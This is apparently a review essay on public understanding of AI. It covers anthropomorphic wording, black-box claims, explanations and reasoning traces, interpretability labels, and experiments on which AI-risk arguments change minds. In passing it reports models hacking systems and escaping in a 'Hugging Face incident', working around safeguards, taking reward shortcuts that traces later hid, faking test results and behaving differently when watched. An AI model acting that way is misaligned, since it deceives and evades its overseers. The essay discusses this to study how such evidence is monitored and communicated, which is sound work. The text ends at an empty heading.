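### Should anyone say that a model "wants" something?

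Some researchers think people should stop describing AI in human-like terms. The linguist Emily Bender has objected to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model perceives things. Bender, Nanna Inie and colleagues have proposed replacing such terms with more accurate ones. Hou and colleagues summarise the wider criticism, which is that human-like language leads people to overestimate what AI can do, rely on it too much, and perhaps accept it for serious uses such as police facial recognition.

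The critics claim that human-like descriptions of AI are inaccurate and that they affect how readers respond. The evidence for the second claim is thin so far. An earlier experiment by Inie, Bender and others also found that such descriptions made no overall difference to trust. In the 2026 experiment, wording like "the AI decided" didn't noticeably change how much responsibility readers gave to developers or to the AI. But these studies measured immediate reactions in a single session, which can't show the effect of reading every day for years that AI thinks and wants things.

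A defender of Dennett's intentional stance would say that describing AI as having intentions is justified when it helps people predict what a system will do. A programmer who hears that "the model is trying to pass the tests" knows to check whether the software really works, which would not be clear from a list of the model's calculations.

Neutral wording can also mislead people. Writers usually make AI sound less human by making a person the subject of the sentence, so "the model did it" becomes "someone used the model to do it". That is more accurate when a company uses a recommendation system to sell shoes. But if a newspaper wrote that OpenAI had used a model to hack other systems in the Hugging Face incident, readers would think someone at OpenAI intended it. They would look for a culprit and miss the warning about misalignment. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* cautions against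 attributing either too little or too much agency to AI.

The critics' point about accuracy still applies to particular words. "The model wants your approval" may correctly predict that a chatbot will flatter you, but it also suggests that the chatbot would be hurt if you disagreed. "Training rewarded the model for answers that people liked" makes the same prediction without that implication, and it identifies something the company could change. The longer sentence is usually better when there is room for it. But in a headline about a model working around its safeguards, "trying" may be the most accurate short word.

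## How do people take the claim that AI is a black box, and explanations that claim to open it?

Everyone who read about language models in Hou and colleagues' experiment learned that nobody fully understands them. Researchers often say this, and it is true, but listeners could interpret it in several ways. People are less willing to use an algorithm when they feel they don't understand it, and a short explanation can make them more willing even if it contains almost no information. Explanations are less effective at helping people notice when the AI is wrong.

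Much of this evidence is direct, because the same people read an explanation and then judged the system. But they judged things like a medical app, a loan prediction or the answer to an exam question. None of them judged a claim about whether an AI system is aligned, so any conclusion about such claims is an inference.

### What nobody understands

Developers know how they trained a language model and can record every multiplication that goes into a reply, but for most replies they can't explain what those multiplications do together. Nobody can fully explain why a chatbot chose one piece of advice over another in the way a programmer can explain that a payroll program added up the hours and then applied the overtime rate. Researchers also can't work out from the weights alone how a model will behave in a new situation, so they have to test it.

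"Black box" can also refer to a system that its owner keeps secret. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) point out that people may be unable to see how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it private. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, is private in this way. A commercial chatbot is usually both complex and secret. The company could end the secrecy by giving outsiders access, but only research can deal with the complexity. So if a journalist asks what data a company trained its model on, replying that "nobody really understands these models" doesn't answer the question.

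Some listeners may conclude that AI's makers are incompetent, as we would if an engineer couldn't explain why a bridge stays up. That is too harsh, because people often use things safely before they understand them. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing quite how they worked, and learned from experience which doses were safe. But a good record in tests is weaker evidence for an AI model than for an anaesthetic, because the model might act differently when it is being watched.

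Researchers have explained parts of these models, such as how Claude rhymes, and have no proof that the rest can't be explained. But some people may think of AI as a mystery that science can't explain.

A third conclusion is that nobody can trust any claim about an AI's safety, which is right about some claims and wrong about others. Suppose a company reports that its model refused 98 out of 100 requests for help with making a poison. Anyone with access can check this by counting refusals, without understanding the model. But if the company says that the model has no hidden goals, tests like this can't confirm it, because a model with hidden goals might behave well in every test. The less anyone understands the inside of the model, the less reason there is to believe that claim.

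It is unclear which of these conclusions most people draw. When researchers tested the black-box claim as an argument that AI is dangerous, its effect was weak.

### Doctors are black boxes too

People accept some experts whose reasoning they can't see. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) asked people how well they understood the way a doctor, or an algorithm, checks skin scans for cancer. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.08 for the doctor and 3.99 for the algorithm. After participants had to explain the process step by step, their ratings fell to 4.52 for the doctor and 3.83 for the algorithm, which narrowed the gap by more than a third.

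People overestimated how well they understood both the AI and the doctor, but especially the doctor. A doctor looking at a mole and thinking about it sounds familiar, which may hide the fact that most patients don't know what the doctor is looking for.

People were also less willing to use the algorithm because they felt they understood it less. This evidence is causal, because Cadario and colleagues randomly gave some participants a simple diagram of how the diagnosis works. In one experiment, willingness to use the algorithm was 4.61 without the diagram and 5.31 with it, almost the same as for a doctor. The effect also appeared outside the laboratory, in a test of two Google adverts for a skin cancer app that were shown about 14,000 times in all. People clicked on the plain advert 3.29% of the time, and on one that mentioned a mole's shape, size and colour 6.36% of the time.

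The explanations were very thin. One diagram showed the algorithm comparing a mole with a library of moles that doctors already knew to be harmless or cancerous. This is close to the lookup view, but image-recognition systems typically learn from such a library during training and don't go back to it for each new picture. The diagram also didn't show how often the algorithm was right, which a patient would most want to know. It gave people little reason to become more willing to use the algorithm, though they may have been right to, because medical algorithms often do better than doctors.

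Defenders of AI sometimes argue that nobody can look inside a doctor's brain either. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects AI only because it is opaque. It doesn't show that we should trust AI and doctors equally, because we have other reasons to trust doctors. They pass examinations and can lose their licences, and we have long experience of how people make mistakes and when they lie. Someone who defends a new AI model this way should be able to give comparable reasons to trust it.

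### Feeling that you understand

Psychologists call the mistake about doctors an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning that people think they can explain how something works until they try. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the experiments in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002. People rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain. They overestimated themselves less on capital cities, film plots and how to cook pasta, perhaps because it is easier to notice that you can't name a capital.

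One cause may be that "How does this work?" can mean either how to use something or what its mechanism is. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker, who asks how it works but has no interest in radio waves. The paper suggests that people then mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing its mechanism. Someone who gets good recipes from a chatbot every evening does understand how it works in the first sense.

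Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI produce the same illusion. Their participants played the part of lenders and saw 16 loan applications, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The explanation split every estimate into contributions from seven facts about the applicant:

estimated risk = 32% + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₇.

The 32% is the share of loans in the data that went wrong, and each *c* is the number of percentage points that one fact adds to or subtracts from the estimate. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate by 7 points. The method calculates these numbers, known as Shapley values, so that adding them to the 32% always gives the AI's estimate. But the facts interact, so the same fact can matter a lot for one applicant and hardly at all for another. Someone who studies a few applications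 can easily infer a rule that doesn't hold for the others.

In the online version of the study, 107 people rated their understanding five times.

| After | Average rating (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Seeing the estimates without explanations | 4.33 |
| Seeing the explanations | 4.75 |
| Describing in writing how the AI worked | 4.61 |
| Predicting eight of the AI's decisions | 4.63 |
| Learning how many predictions were right | 3.64 |

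On average they got 2.66 of the eight predictions right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. They had learned something, but much less than they thought, and they finished less confident than before they saw any explanation. The rise from 4.33 to 4.75 may not be entirely due to the explanations, because by then people had spent longer looking at loans.

Describing the AI in writing hardly lowered these people's confidence. In a second version of the study, with 40 people and a moderator on a video call, it lowered their average confidence from 4.60 to 3.95. Chromik and colleagues expected the moderator to make people think harder, and these participants did spend longer on every task. Most people who read about AI have no moderator and never take a test, so they may never find out how little they understood. A company that asks users whether an explanation helped will learn how they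 felt at the stage where the table shows the highest confidence.

People have the same illusion about chatbots. *Overconfidence without Understanding* tested how explanations from a chatbot affected 102 university students, and according to its full title, such explanations make the illusion worse. In *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (Elsayed and Verheyen, 2024), 80 students, none of them in computer science, explained step by step how ChatGPT produces its replies. Afterwards they felt they understood it less, but they were just as willing as before to hand in its text as their own work, and found doing so just as acceptable. Another 90 students read a university's warning against this, which mentioned unreliable sources and the risk of getting caught. The warning didn't change their willingness either, though afterwards they felt they understood ChatGPT better.

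Cadario and colleagues made people more willing to use an algorithm by making them feel that they understood it. Elsayed and Verheyen didn't find the reverse, that making people feel they understand AI less makes them less willing to use it. This may be because a student who is tempted to cheat cares more about the deadline than about how AI works. Showing people that they don't understand AI may make them humbler without changing which claims they accept.

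### Explanations with nothing in them

In a 1970s experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When they had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when told they were in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier.

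Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real ones, which included details such as calories and the app's confidence level.

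Participants were asked whether they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. The median answer was neutral in the group without explanations, "agree" with empty explanations, and "strongly agree" with real ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody without an explanation chose it for the mother, but four of the ten people in each of the other two groups did. With such small groups this could be partly chance, and planning lunch isn't a serious decision. Still, all thirty participants had a background in IT, so knowing about computers didn't keep them from being swayed by empty explanations.

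Another experiment had the opposite result. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people judge whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with an AI's prediction to help them. Some also got a bogus explanation, which was plausible but had little to do with how the AI made its prediction. Fewer of these people followed the AI, and participants tended to rely on their own intuition. People usually have opinions about songs, and an explanation gives them something to disagree with. They have no such opinions about how an app calculates a diet or how a laboratory tests a model for deception, so those cases may be more like the photocopier case.

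Irrelevant science can also make an explanation more appealing. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and her colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings. The bad ones only restated the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans or brain circuits that added nothing to the argument. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students but not among neuroscientists. The neuroscientists rated good explanations lower when they contained it.

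Later research has confirmed the effect but suggests it is smaller. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments found a mild effect on laypeople. In an online study of 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience helped mainly with less expert participants, and that people at every level still preferred good explanations to bad ones. Among 887 biology and biochemistry students who rated explanations of a single finding, the neuroscience didn't help at all. On a scale from −2 to 2, a good explanation scored 0.83 without it and 0.28 with it.

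The IT people accepted empty remarks about an algorithm, whereas neuroscientists resist bad neuroscience. The IT people knew about computers but had no way to check what this algorithm did. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan et al., 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI read an AI's explanations. Both groups trusted numerical explanations too much. Those with an AI background took the numbers as a sign of logical calculation, while the others took them as a sign of intelligence even though they couldn't interpret them. A technical audience may therefore accept a weak explanation of a model as readily as a lay audience does.

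### When a language model explains its answer

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, and the reasons read just as smoothly when the answer is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from Theta, the made-up model also used in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Half of the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

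| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. If Theta is right a share *p* of the time, adding an explanation changes the share of questions that people get right by

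11.0*p* − 4.6(1 − *p*) percentage points,

which is positive as long as Theta is right more than about 30% of the time. Explanations can therefore improve people's results on average and still produce more false trust, which is a good bargain for quiz questions but a bad one when a single wrong answer could do great harm.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a right answer with no explanation or sources, 71.4% said they were likely to ask one, compared with 28.2% when it added an explanation.

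Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as we would hope explanations do, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a link. Contradictions also helped, as agreement with wrong answers was 83.3% when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and Kim and colleagues hadn't planned this, so those three questions might have been easier for other reasons. But Chen and colleagues saw a similar drop when they added contradictions deliberately.

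### Reasoning traces

Unlike an ordinary explanation, which follows the answer, a reasoning trace comes before it and looks like the model's working, so people might expect it to show how the model got there. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how traces affect people who can't check the answer themselves. Participants had finished high school and looked at eight problems from a notoriously hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly, and participants earned 25 cents each time they judged correctly whether it was right.

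Of the five groups of 25, the first saw only the answer. The second also saw the full trace from the model DeepSeek R1. The third saw the answer and a summary of the trace, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic show users summaries instead of the original. For the fourth group, a different model wrote an argument that the answer was correct, and for the fifth it wrote arguments for and against the answer.

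| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The paper concludes that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and that they increase false trust. The figures don't support this for traces. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the trace helped them a little. The last column shows the paper's own measure of false trust, which is highest for people who saw no explanation. The paper attributes this to their limited knowledge of the subject, but the other groups had the same limitation.

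Acceptance of wrong answers was about four points higher among people who read the one-sided argument. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so chance could produce a difference at least that large. Presenting arguments both for and against looks best, but that result is based on equally few judgments. The table mainly shows that people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, whatever they read.

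The results were clearer when people were asked whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the traces, even though the one-sided arguments came from a model that hadn't solved the problem and had been told to defend the answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and nearly half of the answers they accepted were wrong. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted the answer only 35.6% of the time, and their judgments were more accurate. Palod and colleagues note that the models that write such explanations were trained with rewards for replies people like, and that people like to feel they understand.

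*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice when a model's reasoning is faulty. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture with a short description, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable, and the steps leading to that verdict. The researchers had damaged some sets of steps and left the rest intact.

| The reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Trust in the system (1–7) |
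|---|---|---|
| Was sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Left out an important step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Included an invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |
| Contradicted itself | 69.0% | 2.33 |

Readers trusted the system less when its reasoning contained made-up claims or contradictions, but most didn't notice missing steps. When steps were missing, 39.4% reported an error, and the true rate of noticing was probably lower, because about 15% reported an error even when there wasn't one. The researchers also asked everyone directly whether the reasoning contained an error, which few people ask themselves when they read a chatbot's reply. Missing steps were also the most common fault the researchers found in the reasoning of six real models. If people read safety reports in the same way, they will notice a false statement more often than a test the company left out.

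Confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds that a reader reported an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording, but trust stayed the same. A survey that measured only trust would therefore have shown no effect of tone. Park and colleagues also found that trust correlated strongly with agreement (0.82), which suggests that people judged the system largely by whether they liked its verdict. But participants reported both trust and agreement in the same short survey, and a good argument can make people agree with a verdict as well as trust its source.

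### Is the trace what the model was thinking?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that calling the text a model writes before its answer "thinking" gives people false confidence. They note that training software usually checks only the final answer, and makes whatever text led to a correct one more likely. A trace full of mistakes gets the same reward as a perfect one if the final answer is right, and nothing in this process requires the text to make sense to a human reader.

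Traces mostly make sense, but developers have worked to make them readable. An early version of DeepSeek's model mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and the company gave the released version extra training partly to stop this. DeepSeek also drew attention to moments when the model wrote "aha" in the middle of a problem, as if it had suddenly seen the solution. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person says "aha" because something has changed in their mind, but when the model writes it, the only change is one more word in the text it is continuing. They accept that writing a trace improves the model's answers, but deny that readers can use the trace to see how the model works.

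That word can still change everything the model writes next, so it may matter even if it doesn't record an insight. A trace can also be useful without being a faithful record. A teacher can use the crossed-out working on a page to catch a pupil copying, without believing that the page shows everything the pupil thought. Palod and colleagues' participants judged answers slightly more accurately with a trace than without one (60.4% correct against 53.8%).

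The case for monitoring is stronger. At the start of Google's training run, the model openly wrote in its traces about nearly nine out of ten of the shortcuts Google found. A developer who refused to read the traces because they aren't real thoughts would have ignored that evidence. By the end of the run, relying on the traces would have meant missing more than a third of the shortcuts.

Both sides can be right, because traces are better evidence of misbehaviour than of good behaviour. If a model writes that it will fake the test results and then fakes them, the problem is clear without a theory of how models think. A clean trace is much weaker evidence, since the model may have faked the results without writing about it. A company that publishes a worrying trace therefore deserves more belief than one that says it has read its model's thoughts and found nothing wrong. Someone with the mind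 view could easily conclude the opposite, because reading another person's private thoughts and finding nothing bad would be very reassuring.

### Labels and diagrams

Interpretability researchers examine a model's calculations rather than relying on what it says. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that go with a particular concept, and label each one. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature in a Claude model that was active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers increased the feature's activity, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. Researchers also draw circuit diagrams, which show how some features affect others as the model produces an answer.

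None of the experiments above showed people a feature label or a circuit diagram, so we have to infer how the public would react to them. Labels will probably seem to explain more than they do. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people prefer explanations that add a label, even if the label explains nothing. If a newspaper reports that scientists have found a model's "deception feature", readers may think they can now tell when the model is lying. But such a feature might also be active when the model summarises a spy novel. The bridge result is more convincing because the researchers changed the feature and the model's behaviour changed with it.

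Diagrams of AI models may persuade people less than we would think. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* notes that two reviews and several further studies failed to replicate an early finding that pictures of brains make scientific claims more convincing. The finding that irrelevant neuroscience appeals to people has held up better. If people respond to AI similarly, the words "researchers looked inside the model" will persuade them more than the accompanying diagram.

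People may also judge a model by whether its methods look human. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image-recognition system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude adds two numbers by estimating the sum and, separately, working out its exact last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in school. The real method is odd but gives the right answer, and a reader who learns about it might trust the model's arithmetic less. The rhyme result could have the opposite effect, because poets also plan rhymes.

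People's existing beliefs will matter too. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014), participants read a newspaper article about an imaginary neuroscience study. They thought the study was sound when its result suited their beliefs, and criticised the same study when it didn't. Someone who fears AI may take the rhyme result as proof that models scheme, while someone who likes AI may take it as proof that scientists have opened the black box.

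An experiment could test much of this cheaply. Researchers would show people a real interpretability finding with its label, the same finding with a code number in place of the label, and a false finding that looks just as technical. They would then ask people what the model will do next and how safe it seems. If the false finding reassured people as much as the real one, we would know they were responding to how the explanation looked.

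## Which arguments about AI danger change minds, and by how much?

Most people who read a short argument that AI could be catastrophic don't change their estimate of the danger. Of those who do, some raise it and others lower it. An hour-long event moved a willing audience further. When people choose which message would make them act, they prefer warnings about jobs and children to warnings about extinction. None of the studies of the public included a question about how participants thought AI worked, so we can only infer how their pictures of AI affected the results.

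### Eleven short arguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls the research group ran in 2024. About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the largest poll. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of ten arguments for this danger, or a control text, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. The polls are direct evidence about persuasion because the same people gave both estimates.

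In the largest poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. If the people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. For the ten real arguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3% (presumably percentage points). The average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%.

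In the first poll, by contrast, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same, though many of those who lowered it called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts had printed counterarguments under each argument, and when it removed them, estimates rose overall. The counterarguments probably caused the drop, but different people took each poll, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that showed the counterarguments to a random half of participants.

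AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists counterarguments without replies, so readers finished on an unanswered objection. For instance, one argument is that AI will dominate humans because humans dominate less intelligent animals. The objection is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to dominate them. People who lowered their estimate of the risk after reading this may have been responding sensibly. A small rise after a one-sided text is also weak evidence of how people would respond to a public debate, where they would hear both objections and replies.

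The control text was presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Of the eleven texts, it ranked third from last at raising people's estimates of the risk, which is roughly where a control should rank. But people rated it the third most compelling, though some may have meant only that the claim about music was convincing. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling and cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. A campaign that tests its messages by asking people how compelling they are could easily pick one that does little to raise their estimates, or even lowers them.

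The way people entered their answers also mattered. With a slider, more people raised their estimates and more lowered them, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People who chose from buttons gave lower initial estimates, possibly because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look normal. AI Impacts calls the polls "small and scrappy" and didn't check them carefully for errors. Only about 45 people in the largest poll would have read each argument, so a few people could change the ranking.

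### What the arguments assume about AI

The table groups the arguments by how well they raised estimates. The last column is an inference from their wording.

| Argument | What the reader has to accept | Effect on estimates | View of AI it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to impose a future that others would find catastrophic | Strongest | None |
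| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the development of dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them | Strongest | None |
| Speed | AI makes events move too fast for people to control them | Strongest | None |
| Second species | AI will be like a species with greater abilities than ours | Middle | Close to the mind view |
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI systems will pursue goals that are bad for people | Middle | AI has goals, as in the mind view |
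| Inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better | Middle | None |
| Black boxes | Nobody understands how these systems work, so they are more likely to do unwanted things | Weak | Black-box view |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will make harmful competition more intense | Weak | None |
| Large impacts | Large changes generally bring large risks | Weak | None |
| Expert opinion | Experts often see a chance of catastrophe of, say, 0.4% to 5% | Weakest | None |

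The strongest arguments depend only on AI being a powerful technology, so people can accept them even if they think programmers wrote all its rules. That belief may make the first argument more frightening, because a machine that does exactly what it is told would be very useful to a dictator. The argument about competent agents is harder for these people to accept, because it depends on an AI having goals that its makers didn't want.

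This ranking is roughly what we would expect if people judge an argument by how well it fits their picture of AI. But the arguments about competition and large impacts don't depend on what happens inside an AI either, and they did badly. Those two arguments are vague, whereas it is easy to imagine someone using AI to make a weapon, so people may simply find concrete dangers more persuasive.

The black-box argument could have failed for several reasons. People who think programmers wrote an AI's rules will reject the claim that developers don't understand how their systems work, and people who already see AI as a black box learn nothing new from it. Even readers who newly accept the claim have to get from "these systems may do unwanted things" to human extinction. The argument supports that step with little more than the claim that the systems may be powerful, so its weak effect is partly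 due to a gap in the argument itself.

The last row does not show that people ignore experts. Half of the participants started with an estimate of 11% or more, and the argument told them that experts often say 5% or less, so those who trusted the experts should have lowered their estimates. Researchers could measure how far people defer to experts by randomly varying the figure attributed to experts and checking whether readers' estimates follow it.

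### An evening at Harvard

Among studies in which researchers asked people for a probability twice, the largest shifts came from the Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions for about 35 minutes from Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and for another 13 from the audience. Kestin's objections included that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

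About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed both surveys. Of these, 29 chose a higher range for the probability of catastrophe afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same range. The average rise of about 6 percentage points is rough, because people chose from seven broad ranges and moving one range in the middle of the scale counted as 20 points.

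| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people's estimates were barely related to how much they had heard about the subject. Afterwards, those who had heard less tended to give higher estimates. Perhaps the better-informed had already taken the arguments into account. The newcomers may also have been less able to spot weaknesses in them. The survey data don't distinguish between these explanations, and the result for experts is based on two people.

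People's average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Newcomers' confidence rose most, by 0.80. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people felt clearer about the subject after updating their beliefs. But people often feel they understand a machine better after an explanation that taught them little, so a rise in confidence doesn't show that their estimates improved.

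The six-point shift is a poor guide to how the same event would affect the general public. The audience's average estimate started at about 50%, twice that of AI Impacts' participants. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average answer to a similar question was 16.2% and the median was 5%. The Harvard question also included the assumption that AI companies would face little outside interference, which may have pushed answers up. Some people may also have raised their estimates out of politeness to the speaker, although the survey was anonymous.

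Other studies report larger effects, but they measured concern, not probability. In a pilot experiment by Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they were more concerned. It is easy to say "more concerned" after reading something alarming, and the answer doesn't show how concerned the person was to begin with. *AI x risk in the news* reports before-and-after tests of news items, and one item from *The Economist* raised concern by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Hou and colleagues' text about AI's dangers made readers think worse of AI's effect on society, but its effect on their fear of losing control was unclear.

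### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract people from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants were mostly American, with 1,500 from the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent.

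The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, it was only 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, and about three or four of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none were true.

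Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But they also rated those harms 0.36 points more likely. Neither result held up well after the correction, and neither appeared in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, which is reasonable, since the question was about the next ten years and some of those harms had already happened.

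The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make readers care less about bias or misinformation, but they can't show how newspapers and governments divide their attention. Readers can rate two dangers as serious at the same time, whereas editors have limited space and regulators have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings don't settle whether extinction warnings affect funding and regulators' attention. It also suggests that human-like descriptions of AI could make speculative dangers more vivid, but says this still needs to be tested.

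### Convincing people and getting them to act

Someone can believe that AI might cause human extinction and never mention it to their representative. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would make people act. They work for organisations that campaign on AI, shape AI policy or run campaigns for others, and they aim to mobilise the public in favour of regulation.

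The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from calling every message important.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health did worse. Messages about extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

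The scores are relative because people had to pick a winner every time. People found a message about jobs more motivating than one about extinction, but the scores don't measure whether anyone would sign a petition after reading either. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

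The test also can't show whether people found the extinction messages false. They may have believed them and still worried more about rent. When Rethink Priorities asked people why they rejected the statement on extinction, the most common answer was that other things mattered more. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, among other psychological reasons for the weak result, that people avoid thoughts of death and underestimate exponential growth. They admit that nobody has shown that these mechanisms affect how people respond to AI.

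Most warnings about jobs aren't alignment claims. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants could still replace an accountant, and she can see that danger without knowing what happens inside the AI. This may be why warnings about jobs work on so many kinds of people, but a successful campaign about jobs wouldn't show that the public had accepted any claims about misalignment.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that pressure over everyday harms will lead to rules, such as independent audits and safety tests before release, that also reduce catastrophic risks. They concede that it might instead lead to shallow measures such as age limits for chatbots. Someone who signed a petition to protect their job could also reasonably object if the organisers later presented the signature as support for action on extinction risk.

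### When the danger has an example

Trippenbach and colleagues argued in 2025 that people struggle to take an AI takeover seriously because nothing like it has ever happened. In 2026 the Hugging Face incident gave campaigners a real example of an escaped model.

The story seemed to persuade people in Engagious's focus groups. Most hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Liberals, unlike conservatives, had already found warnings from technology executives fairly convincing. The firm didn't report how many people took part or what scores they gave, so its tests justify running an experiment but don't measure how persuasive the story is.

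Awareness of the danger has risen too. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports surveys by Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, that asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The share listing AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Each survey had about 300 participants, so chance would not easily explain the latest rise. The group guesses that faster progress in AI and news about misbehaving models caused it. But the participants came from Prolific, so they may not represent the public, and someone who has heard about the danger can list AI third without thinking it likely.

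People with different pictures of AI may learn different things from the same incident. Someone with the mind view might see an AI that wanted to get out, while someone with the programmed-rules view might see a company that configured its test badly. Both could become more worried, but they would probably support different remedies. A survey that measured only how worried they were would miss this difference.

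### An experiment that would test the link

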